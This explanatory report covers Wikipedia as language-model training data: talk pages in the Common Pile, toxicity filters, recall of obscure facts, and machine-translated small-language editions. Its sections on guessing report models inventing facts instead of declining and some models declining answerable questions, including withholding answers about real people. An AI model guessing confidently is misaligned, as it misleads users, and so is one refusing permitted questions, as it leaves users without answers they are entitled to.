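
Most Wikipedia datasets contain only articles, so a decline in discussion does not directly reduce their content. Dataset builders may leave out talk pages largely because articles are easier to use. Talk page dumps are free to download, but Johnson and colleagues found no standard cleaned version, only one-off research collections such as WikiConv. The standard article dataset had more than 100,000 downloads in August 2024. Wikimedia Enterprise's newer structured dataset on Hugging Face also consists of articles, as does the version it updated on Kaggle in May 2026.

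Talk pages are also harder to clean. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) extracted 95.1 million comments from English Wikipedia for *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks. About a third of the comments, and almost half of those on user talk pages, came from bots or standard message templates. A developer who includes talk pages without removing these messages gets millions of near-identical welcomes and warnings.

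### How the Common Pile includes talk pages

The main exception is the eight-terabyte Common Pile, which includes talk pages. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They used only the latest version of each page in the March 2025 dumps of eight English-language Wikimedia wikis: Wikipedia, Wiktionary, Wikisource, Wikibooks, Wikiquote, Wikinews, Wikiversity and Wikivoyage.

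A program called wtf_wikipedia then converted the wikitext to plain text. This step is riskier for talk pages than for articles because the colons that indent a reply are often the only record of which comment it answers. If a converter drops them, the comments stay in order but readers can't tell who is replying to whom.

A language classifier then removed pages that did not appear to be in English, and a length filter removed very short ones. Another step replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. This also hid unregistered editors, who at that time still appeared under their IP addresses. It did not replace registered usernames, which some people base on their real names.

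In the last cleaning step, the team compared documents across the whole collection and treated any two as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words). This should catch many of the standard messages on user talk pages, at least where a page contains little else.

Cleaning reduced the Wikimedia portion from 64.0 million documents to 16.3 million, but its size fell only from 90.5 to 57.4 gigabytes. The discarded pages averaged about 700 bytes, or roughly a hundred words, so most were probably redirects, stubs and nearly empty talk pages.

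Kandpal and colleagues do not count talk pages separately. At their conversion rate, 57.4 gigabytes is about 14 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in the English Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available for Olmo 3. Talk pages could account for much of the difference, but so could Wikisource, which holds transcriptions of whole books.

### The wiki share of training

To decide how heavily to use each source, the team trained small test models with 1.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model on 28 billion tokens from a single source, and tested only sources large enough to fill that amount with fewer than four repetitions. The team scored the models on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, then set the mixing weights by judgement, aiming for at most six repetitions of any source in a trillion tokens. They assumed the smaller, untested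 sources were good and gave them six repetitions as well.

The Wikimedia wikis received the maximum weight. Clayoquot and Bayer (2025) point out in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*, an article in the Wikipedia editors' newsletter, that 18 other sources did too. The collection also includes a separate set of wikis that the Wikimedia Foundation does not run.

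Training made six passes through their 57.4 gigabytes, for a total of 344.4 gigabytes, or 8.6% of the 3,997.4 gigabytes in the full mixture. A short final stage of training used only selected sources.

| | Share of filtered text | Passes, main stage | Share of main stage | Share of final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia wikis | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Other wikis | 0.7% | 4 | 1.4% | none |
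| All wikis | 3.9% | | 10.0% | 15.3% |

The resulting model, Comma v0.1-1T, was trained on about 965 billion tokens in the main stage and about 38 billion in the final stage. Over the whole run, Wikimedia wikis therefore supplied 8.9% of the training text, and all wikis together supplied 10.2%. A second model was trained on the same mixture for twice as long, which meant about twelve passes through each Wikimedia page.

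These shares are far above the 0.04% to 0.3% in the main training stages of Olmo 3 and Soofi S. If talk pages make a noticeable difference to a model, the difference should be easier to find in the Comma models than in most others.

### A toxicity filter built from editors' comments

Talk-page comments also influenced which other documents went into the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues ran 12 of its 30 sources through two toxicity classifiers, programs that score text for abusive or obscene content. The classifiers were trained on talk-page comments from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

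Hua and colleagues, three of whom worked at Jigsaw, describe those data as Wikipedia comments. The comments very probably come from the collection that Wulczyn and colleagues assembled at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. Wulczyn and colleagues compared successive versions of each article's talk page and each user's talk page and extracted the text each edit added. After removing messages from bots and templates, they had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

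A classifier needs many examples of abuse, but only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were personal attacks. The researchers therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, written around the time of the block. Of these comments, 16.9% were attacks. At least ten paid online workers judged each of 115,737 comments. Cécillon and colleagues describe a companion set of 159,686 comments from the same collection, labelled for toxicity, meaning how likely a comment was to make other people want to leave the conversation. This set most resembles the Jigsaw competition data.

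The workers who labelled the attacks often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues also warn that the workers' idea of a personal attack may differ from the Wikipedia community's. A filter used on court opinions, old books and chat logs therefore depends on how paid workers judged arguments between Wikipedia editors.

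Kandpal and colleagues did not apply the abuse filter to the Wikimedia wikis, so the talk pages that had supplied the examples of abuse went into the training data unchecked. The team may have thought that the articles did not need filtering, but a single setting covered both articles and talk pages.

### What a model might learn from talk pages

Johnson and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to talk pages because editors use them to work out whether a source is reliable, whether an article is fair and whether a subject deserves an article. Articles reflect these decisions but rarely explain them. A model trained on the discussions might learn why a company's press release is a poor source for claims about the company's products, which it could hardly learn from articles that omit the press release.

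There is some evidence that the discussions contain patterns a model can learn. Johnson and colleagues describe a study in which Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023) trained a language model on deletion debates in English, German and Turkish. The model predicted from an editor's comment whether the editor wanted to delete the article and which policy they would cite. The task was narrow and used labelled examples, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from unlabelled talk pages during pretraining. Johnson and colleagues also think it undesirable to use AI to judge sources, except perhaps to summarise the discussions.

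Many discussions also lack a clear result. Im and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Reeves and colleagues, studied 7,316 formal requests for comment and found that many were less effective than they could have been because editors lacked the confidence to close them and act on the outcome. A debate that nobody closed gives a model the arguments for each side but no sign of which side the community accepted.

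The other argument for including talk pages is that they are conversations, and chatbots need to hold conversations. Kandpal and colleagues make this case for online forums in general. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), which presents a large collection of Italian forum posts, suggests that such text may also improve problem-solving, because many users ask for practical help and receive it. Neither work tests its claim on Wikipedia talk pages.

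Talk pages seem a poor source of long conversations. *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* (2024) studied the structure of discussions in WikiConv. Of 1.3 million usable threads with more than one post, 1.1 million had exactly two. The study had to discard threads with broken reply links, which may have removed more of the long ones, but the imbalance is large. The Common Pile already has plenty of dialogue. Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), GitHub discussions and Ubuntu chat logs together make up about 20% of its training mixture. If talk pages add anything distinctive, it is more likely their arguments about sources.

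### Abuse, privacy and rejected claims

Abuse, the most obvious reason to leave talk pages out, is a weaker reason than it first appears, because only about 1% of comments are personal attacks and editors remove many of the worst. Hua and colleagues found that people other than the author deleted over 82% of severely toxic comments within a day, and nearly 33% of toxic comments overall. The Common Pile uses only the current versions of pages, which therefore contain much less severe abuse than the full history, where deleted comments remain. If fewer volunteers watch talk pages, abuse will stay up longer and more of it will end up in dumps of current pages.

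Personal data is harder to deal with. Editors sign their comments with a username and the time, so talk pages record who argued with whom, about what and when. Discussions about living people can also include allegations that editors kept out of the article because nobody could support them. The Common Pile's filter detects email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which have regular formats, but it can't detect unsupported allegations. If an editor later removes an allegation from the talk page, it remains in the March 2025 dump and in any model trained on that dump.

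Rejected claims are a problem even when they involve nobody's privacy. For example, an editor might propose a wrong date for the founding of the 10th Tank Corps, citing a grandfather's diary, and two others might explain why Wikipedia cannot use the diary. The wrong date stays on the talk page even though it never enters the article. Pretraining on that page makes the sentence with the wrong date more probable, as well as the replies. A capable model may learn that the date was disputed, particularly if the whole exchange fits within the text it processes at once. The risk with retrieval is simpler, because a search could return the first comment without the replies.

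Editors' expectations also matter, though there is little evidence about them. Wikipedia's free licence permits this kind of reuse, and Clayoquot and Bayer expect few Wikipedians to object to their content being in such datasets if the licence and attribution details are correct. They add that the models trained on the data raise more complex questions. They are discussing Wikimedia content in general and do not cite a survey. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models. This is especially likely for a talk-page comment, which its author may have written years ago for one other editor.

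### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of talk pages on a language model. Kandpal and colleagues came close by using test models to measure how useful each source is, but they treated the Wikimedia wikis as a single source, articles and talk pages together. The finished Comma v0.1-1T scored about as well on average as other models of the same size and training budget. That suggests talk pages do no dramatic damage when the wikis make up 9% of training, but a small benefit or harm could go undetected.

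The same team ran the right kind of comparison on a different source, training one 1.7-billion-parameter model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without a collection of question-and-answer and similar task datasets. Without the collection, the average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0. Repeating this with and without talk pages would take about as much compute as training two of their test models. Both versions would need the same number of training tokens and passes through each article, with neutral text in place of the talk pages. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure how often the model had processed the articles.

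The tests would also have to change, because the seven that the team used cover school science, general knowledge and common sense, and none measures whether a model can judge a source or follow an argument between several people. Suitable tests would measure whether the model can tell which of two sources better supports a claim, whether it repeats claims that editors had rejected on talk pages, and whether it produces more abuse or personal information than the version trained without those pages.

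## Thinly covered subjects and what models get wrong about them

Volunteers choose what they write about, and they can only write what published sources support. English Wikipedia is therefore detailed on some subjects and thin on others. Models tend to give worse answers about subjects that few people write about. Wikipedia's gaps are only part of the reason, because the rest of the web also has little on many of the same subjects.

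### Women, places and specialist subjects

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies were about women, up from 15.53% in October 2014, according to WikiProject Women in Red, whose members began writing articles about women shortly after the 2014 count. The share changes slowly because new biographies are added to about two million existing ones. The project's counts imply that English Wikipedia gained about 16,000 biographies in the fourteen weeks after 14 March 2026, and that biographies of women made up roughly 29% of the increase.

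The best recent figures on the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, come from the database Wikidata. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that Western nationalities had 5.5 times their expected share of the people in the database and Global South nationalities 0.27 times, a twentyfold difference. *SQuIREL* (2026), which compares how complete Wikidata entries are, had entries for 12,645 British writers and 1,822 Nigerian ones, although Nigeria has more than three times Britain's population. These figures are only a rough guide to English Wikipedia, since many people in Wikidata have no English article.

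The difference between popular culture and specialist subjects is harder to measure, and specialist subjects do not always fare worse. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), a review of recent research, describes a study of biomedical articles which found that readers mostly wanted topics close to human life, while editors put most of their citation work into basic science such as molecular biology. Relative to what people read, the specialist material was better sourced. However, the study covered only one field and does not show how films compare with chemistry.

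### Who edits and what has been published

If other people start editing, gaps that come from editors' interests should shrink, but gaps that come from a lack of published sources will not, because editors have nothing to cite.

In surveys collected in *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia*, 85% to 90% of editors were men. Editors' choices seem to affect who has an article. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men. Research by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, described in Fortune (2021), found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion more often than men's.

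The clearest evidence about editors comes from biology. According to PsyPost, earlier studies in sociology, economics and physics had found male academics about twice as likely as female ones to have a biography. Bayer and Czarking0 review a study that followed 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading American research universities. The women were less likely than the men to have an article until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Members of Women in Red or a related project for women scientists wrote 80 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. The women with articles had fewer publications and citations than the men, so a stronger published record does not explain the reversal.

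A few dozen motivated editors could do this because professors at leading universities leave plenty of material to cite. The same approach would do less for people nobody wrote about at the time. Koren (2025) argues in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* that much of the overall gap is historical. He counted women in lists of the most important subjects for an encyclopedia. Women made up about 5% of the 203 people in one of the shortest lists and 17% of the 14,645 in the longest. He extrapolates that women should make up about 25% of two million biographies, but that figure rests on five lists, all compiled by Wikipedia editors.

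*Biographical articles in scientific literature* found that women had been the subjects of about 20% of biographical articles in scholarly journals since the 1970s, which is similar to Wikipedia's 20%. The match may be partly luck, because journals and Wikipedia cover different kinds of people. Still, most of the gap between 20% and 50% probably predates Wikipedia, with editors responsible for a smaller part that they can fix.

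For places, it is less clear how much of the uneven coverage comes from a lack of sources and how much from contributors. Rural areas in poor countries have fewer newspapers and archives online, but contributors also create imbalances that differences in sources can't explain. In Wikidata, over 7% of the entries recording a person's languages are for people who speak or write Czech, while Czech speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population. A bulk import by a few contributors is a more likely cause than an unusually large number of published sources about Czechs.

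### How often a fact appears in training text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) links a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

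The document counts are rough, because only a third of the documents the researchers sampled contained enough information to answer the question. People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

To test whether relevant documents improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting some of the documents. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, though the researchers say this made it only slightly worse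 overall.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Page views are a proxy for how much people discuss a subject anywhere on the web, and are not themselves part of the training data. The team tested ten models on 14,000 questions they wrote from Wikidata. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, three models, ranging from 6 billion parameters to the much larger GPT-3, scored between 15% and 19%.

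They then tested retrieval by fetching one Wikipedia paragraph for each question. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by seven points, the net result of two opposite effects:

| Effect of the fetched paragraph on GPT-3 | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 17% | 88% of the time |
| Right answer became wrong | 10% | 14% of the time |

Fetching text for GPT-3 helped mostly on obscure subjects. On popular ones, GPT-3 could often answer correctly without it, and a poorly chosen paragraph could lead it to a wrong answer. The best results came from fetching text only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold.

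The two studies differ on how much increasing a model's size improves its recall of rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also improved steadily on rare facts, but so slowly that a model like BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on them.

### The same pattern in newer models

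Small models are still worse at recalling facts about less-viewed subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and again grouped subjects by page views. The model recalled the right fact in 5% of cases for the least-viewed group and 52% for the most-viewed.

Large models do much better, and their remaining errors seem to have a different cause. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could do this. Then they asked about the fact without the article, in four versions that the model had to get right. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are:

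| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

"Thinking" here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. This evidence suggests that one passage in a rarely read article can be enough for a large model to store a fact, but not to recall it easily. The test probably understates the problem for very obscure subjects, because the researchers dropped any fact whose questions failed a check against web search, which removed more than half of the candidates.

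In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered about 83% correctly on average, but the best models answered only 22% to 28% correctly in the hardest tier. Some of that drop comes from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. Page views don't depend on this sorting, and their correlation with models' success was 0.77 for 78 questions about institutions and places.

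Li also found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points, while newer models of the same size were no better at recalling facts. Improved training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently not at recalling obscure facts. Someone who asks a small model about a Nigerian novelist may still get an answer about as good as one from 2022.

### Four computer scientists

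Li asked models about individual computer scientists, which allows a comparison between people in the same profession. For each person, Li asked for their subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work, and invited the model to say if it did not know them. The table shows four of these scientists, with recognition rates averaged over 140 models.

| Researcher | Citations | Recognition rate |
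|---|---|---|
| Joachims | 53,000 | 97% |
| Suciu | 24,000 | 18% |
| Psaras | 318 | 69% |
| Rao | 15 | 0% |

The simple account, in which more sources lead to better answers, fits Joachims and Rao but not Suciu and Psaras. Psaras has under a fiftieth of Suciu's citations but is associated with IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system. Tutorials and documentation for such a system repeat the names of people connected with it, while a citation usually puts a name only in a reference list.

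Researchers with a Wikipedia article also seem to be recognized more often. Li reports that researchers with either a dedicated article or a very popular piece of software had recognition rates of at least 86%, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar citation counts. This comparison does not separate having an article from having popular software, and Li's audit recorded only whether an article existed, not its length.

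*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) sampled 10,000 Wikipedia subjects. The median article had 311 words, and software extracted an average of about 17 facts per article. In Li's results for institutions and places, models identified a subject's name 30% of the time when one to five language editions had an article on it, and 73% of the time when sixteen or more did. The rate for dates rose less, from 26% to 47%, because most texts that mention a famous bridge do not say when it opened.

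### Guessing and declining to answer

A model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures this with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals. At the test's release in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By September 2026 the best overall score had risen from about 5 to 44 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to Artificial Analysis.

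Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

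The comparison is imperfect because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at a lower setting, and effort can affect guessing. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the effort of the older Claude Opus 4.6, it left 15 of 500 subjects blank instead of 90, and a smaller share of its statements were correct. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much. The lowest on Artificial Analysis's September list, 1%, belonged to a tiny model that declined nearly every question it could not answer.

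The questions come from academic and industry sources, so they do not directly show how models handle people or villages with thin Wikipedia articles. Li's harder tiers come closer to showing this. When Claude models failed to answer those questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining 11% of the time on average, compared with 98% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. But Claude Sonnet 4 probably declined some questions it could have answered. It declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and its overall accuracy was 51%, down from 73%.

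Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and instructed them to return nothing for unknown subjects. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. When a real subject is thinly covered, one model may therefore return nothing while another invents facts.

### From few editors to poor answers

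These studies don't show that models answer badly about a subject because few people edit its articles. None of them counts editors, and Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document in their retraining test, not just the Wikipedia ones.

Other web text could supply facts missing from Wikipedia. For each subject in their sample, Giordano and Razniewski extracted about 94 facts from short web search snippets, more than five times as many as from the Wikipedia article. But about a fifth of the web documents were Wikipedia or Wikidata pages. The sample also left out articles under 2,000 characters, so it provides little evidence about the most thinly covered subjects.

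There is better evidence that subjects thinly covered on Wikipedia are often thinly covered elsewhere on the web. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each corpus held. The ranking for Wikipedia closely matched those for four large web corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Copies of Wikipedia in those corpora may explain some of the match. Public interest probably explains much of the rest, since people everywhere write about the same famous subjects. For subjects that are thinly covered across the web, a few more Wikipedia editors would change little.

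Poor answers about people can also come from a model's later training. Given 100 people with Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32, at least twice as many as for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model withhold answers. If so, the thousands of new biographies of women may not improve answers about those women, though nobody appears to have tested this.

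Editors are likely to matter most for facts that hardly anyone else writes down. Models did much worse on the founding years of towns and other places than the number of Wikipedia language editions covering them would predict. Li explains that a town's founding date typically appears in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while other pages mention the town for its weather, sport or transport. Models did better than predicted on the founding years of academic journals, whose names appear near dates in bibliographies. If no volunteer adds a town's founding date, or if someone adds a wrong one, a model may have little other text from which to learn the correct date.

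## Wikipedias in languages with few native-speaking editors

In some smaller editions of Wikipedia, people who cannot read the language have published much of the text, and no fluent speaker has checked it. A model trained on such an edition can learn incorrect grammar and vocabulary as well as false facts.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, found grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims, including one that Canada had 41 inhabitants. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, many pages looked plausible only to outsiders.

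Bad translations accumulated on the Greenlandic Wikipedia partly because people who post in a language they can't read can't see what is wrong with the text. Patrollers from other editions can recognise a blanked page or a string of insults, but not a sentence full of words that don't exist. Finding and deleting the bad pages fell to Wehr, who had studied Greenlandic and was the only active administrator.

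Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades, according to the Language Committee, which decides whether to close Wikimedia language editions. In its decision of 12 September 2025, which a forum user reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee described most articles as short or unintelligible. The edition's machine-translated text had come first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. The committee closed the edition because of the risk to the language, the lack of real activity and a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Any remaining articles were to move to the Wikimedia Incubator, where people draft new editions.

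The Greenlandic edition had never had a working community of editors, and machine translation allowed outsiders to keep adding pages without one. Machine translation therefore probably did not drive Greenlandic editors away.

### The translation loop

Judah's wider concern was that bad translations on Wikipedia become training data for the next translation system. The loop has five steps:

1. Developers who want software to handle a small language gather whatever text they can find. For languages such as Cherokee and Cree, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections.
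2. They train a system on that text. With so little to learn from, it translates badly. *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020) notes that translation quality often follows the amount of text in a language, so languages that already have plenty get the best translations.
3. Someone who does not speak the language runs an English article through the system and posts the output as a new article.
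4. No fluent editor reads the article, so its errors stay.
5. The next dump or web crawl includes the article, and developers train another system on it.

Small editions are vulnerable because one person can add more articles than all the other editors combined. If fluent speakers have written 500 articles and an outsider posts 1,000 machine translations, two-thirds of the edition is machine-translated. The same 1,000 pages would be about 0.01% of English Wikipedia. The damage can also come sooner than in model collapse, which takes several generations of training, because a poor machine translation system produces broken sentences from its first use.

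Wikipedia can also influence which other web pages developers use. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues point out in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) that a classifier widely used to sort Common Crawl's pages by language was trained on Wikipedia text. If the training examples for a language were bad, the classifier might accept similar text from elsewhere on the web and reject genuine writing in that language.

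Not every small language relies heavily on Wikipedia for training text. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, of which only 2.8 million (0.3%) came from the Yiddish Wikipedia. Most came from about 12,000 digitised books. A language without such an archive depends far more on its Wikipedia.

### Scots and Cebuano

The Scots Wikipedia shows that an edition can fill with poor-quality text without a language model. In August 2020 a reader discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles over several years. Much of the text was English with altered spellings and words from an online dictionary. Scots has far more speakers than Greenlandic, but hardly any of them were checking the site.

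Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has around 20 million speakers and one of the largest Wikipedias, with 6.1 million articles when Tatariya and colleagues audited it. Bots wrote about 99% of them. Most came from Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson that fills in templates with database entries on species and places.

The Scots and Cebuano editions pose different problems for a language model. The Scots articles presented another language's grammar as Scots. The Cebuano articles repeat a few sentence patterns millions of times, which makes Cebuano look much better supplied with text than it is. Tatariya and colleagues believe this text went into the influential multilingual version of BERT.

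### An audit of the non-English editions

Tatariya and colleagues ran every Wikipedia edition except English through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. They reasoned that an edition that loses a lot of text to these filters was not high quality to begin with. Together the filters removed about 29% of documents and 12% of characters.

| Filter | What it removes | Documents removed | Characters removed |
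|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Characters from writing systems the language doesn't use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact match | Articles with identical text | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near match | Articles with mostly the same text | 28.33% | 8.18% |

The script filter affected an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one. The exact-match filter removed almost 60% of Yorùbá articles, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

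The near-match filter treats each article as a set of text fragments. For two articles A and B, it estimates the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The filter scores each pair of articles by dividing the number of fragments they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two village entries have 100 fragments each and share 95, the score is 95/105, or about 0.90. The filter treats anything above 0.85 as a duplicate. It removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese and 47% of the Swedish. In general, editions with a higher share of bot-written articles lost a larger share of their articles.

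The team then sorted the editions into four quality tiers by how much text survived the filters. Greenlandic and Scots were both in the top tier. None of the filters checks whether a sentence makes sense in its language, so nonsense passes if it uses the right alphabet and does not repeat another page. Tatariya and colleagues suggest that dedicated moderators explain why 113 editions in the least-resourced languages reached the top tier. Greenlandic had one dedicated moderator, but the Language Committee found most of its articles short or unintelligible in 2025.

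The team tested whether the removed text had been useful by training small models on the full and filtered versions of 50 editions and measuring how well they sorted text by topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for Cebuano rose by 12%. The score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, fell by 0.12, probably because its edition had only 13,000 articles and lost 54% of them. Removing articles at random generally lowered scores more than filtering did, which suggests that the filters mostly removed text of little value.

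Filtering helped more when the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model to languages it had not covered. The score for Acehnese rose by 0.08 on the topic test, and scores on a reading test rose for all but one of the languages. The researchers also trained new models on 100 editions together, but this experiment is less informative. Both the filtered and unfiltered versions averaged 0.25 on the same reading test, which is the score expected from guessing among four options. All the models were built to analyse text rather than write it, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

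### Measurements of machine-translated text

Developers also collect machine translations by accident from websites other than Wikipedia. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, grouped web sentences that were translations of one another. They found 6.4 billion distinct sentences of this kind in 90 languages, and 57.1% of these belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. The percentage excludes web text for which they found no translation.

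Translated sentences in languages with less text had versions in more languages. The average, including the sentence's own language, was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Translations of sentences with versions in eight or more languages scored 68.3 on an automatic measure, compared with 74.5 for those in only two, as we would expect if software had produced most of the widely translated text. Much of that text seemed to come from trivial English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which people had probably published to earn advertising revenue.

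Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in lower-resource languages. Their evidence is indirect. They had no count of all web sentences for the 36 languages with the least text, and they scored the quality of translations only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Their web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before the latest translation tools came out.

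The evidence for Yiddish is more direct. Katz and colleagues examined about 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a prominent multilingual training corpus. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which shares an alphabet with Yiddish. The team then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on their own cleaner collection. The resulting model outperformed open models of similar size and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer Germanised forms. The comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by machine-translated text, because the other models had probably trained on much less Yiddish of any kind.

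In other languages the amount of bad text varies widely. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual web collection, speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents each and marked unnatural text. But that category was vaguely defined and included lists of search keywords as well as very obvious machine translation. Fluent translations with false content would also have gone unmarked.

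*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged Wikipedia articles that editors had created with the site's translation tool, or that accounts with bot-like names had created or mostly edited. These made up 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European editions. A flagged article may still be good, since a fluent editor could have corrected the translation. The count also misses text that people paste in from an outside translator, because that text carries no label.

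No study appears to have traced the whole cycle in one language, from faulty translations on Wikipedia to training data to worse machine translation. The Greenlandic case shows that people posted faulty translations and that there weren't enough editors to correct them. Such pages probably enter training data, since developers use Wikipedia heavily, and the Yiddish audit found machine translations from the wider web in training data. To measure the effect, researchers would need to train the same translation system with and without the faulty pages and have fluent speakers compare the output.

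### What translation can add

Translation lets a small community offer far more articles than its members could write themselves. Wikipedia's Content Translation tool drafts a translation for an editor to correct, and it added Google Translate in January 2019. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, used difference-in-differences to study the effect of this addition across more than 100 editions. They estimate that it increased the number of translated articles by 139% and brought 12.3 million extra page views over two years. They found no loss of quality. Editors also used the tool to fill gaps, translating women's biographies at twice the rate the existing mix of articles would predict.

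Zhu and Walker attribute the increase to a division of labour. Before machine translation, one person needed to know both the subject and the target language. Now someone who knows the subject can produce a draft and leave a native speaker to finish it. Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost nobody to finish such drafts.

The study's results fit that explanation. The largest editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest, and editions in sub-Saharan African languages gained very little. English's share of source articles also rose from 68% to 81%. Since the smallest editions produced few of the extra articles, the finding on quality provides little evidence about them. At the time, Google Translate covered only about a hundred languages, around a third of those with a Wikipedia, not including Greenlandic.

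### Closing, deleting and limiting

Closing an edition is the most drastic remedy, and it is rare. In April 2026, Wikipedia's list showed 16 closed editions out of 361. Closure stops people from adding bad pages, but existing ones remain in earlier dumps, and crawlers can still copy anything that moves to the Incubator. It also leaves speakers without an encyclopedia in their language, although the Greenlandic edition had few useful articles.

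Deleting bad pages keeps an edition open but requires people who can identify them. The publicity in 2020 brought volunteers to the Scots edition, who corrected or deleted many of the teenager's articles. The Greenlandic edition had Wehr to identify bad pages.

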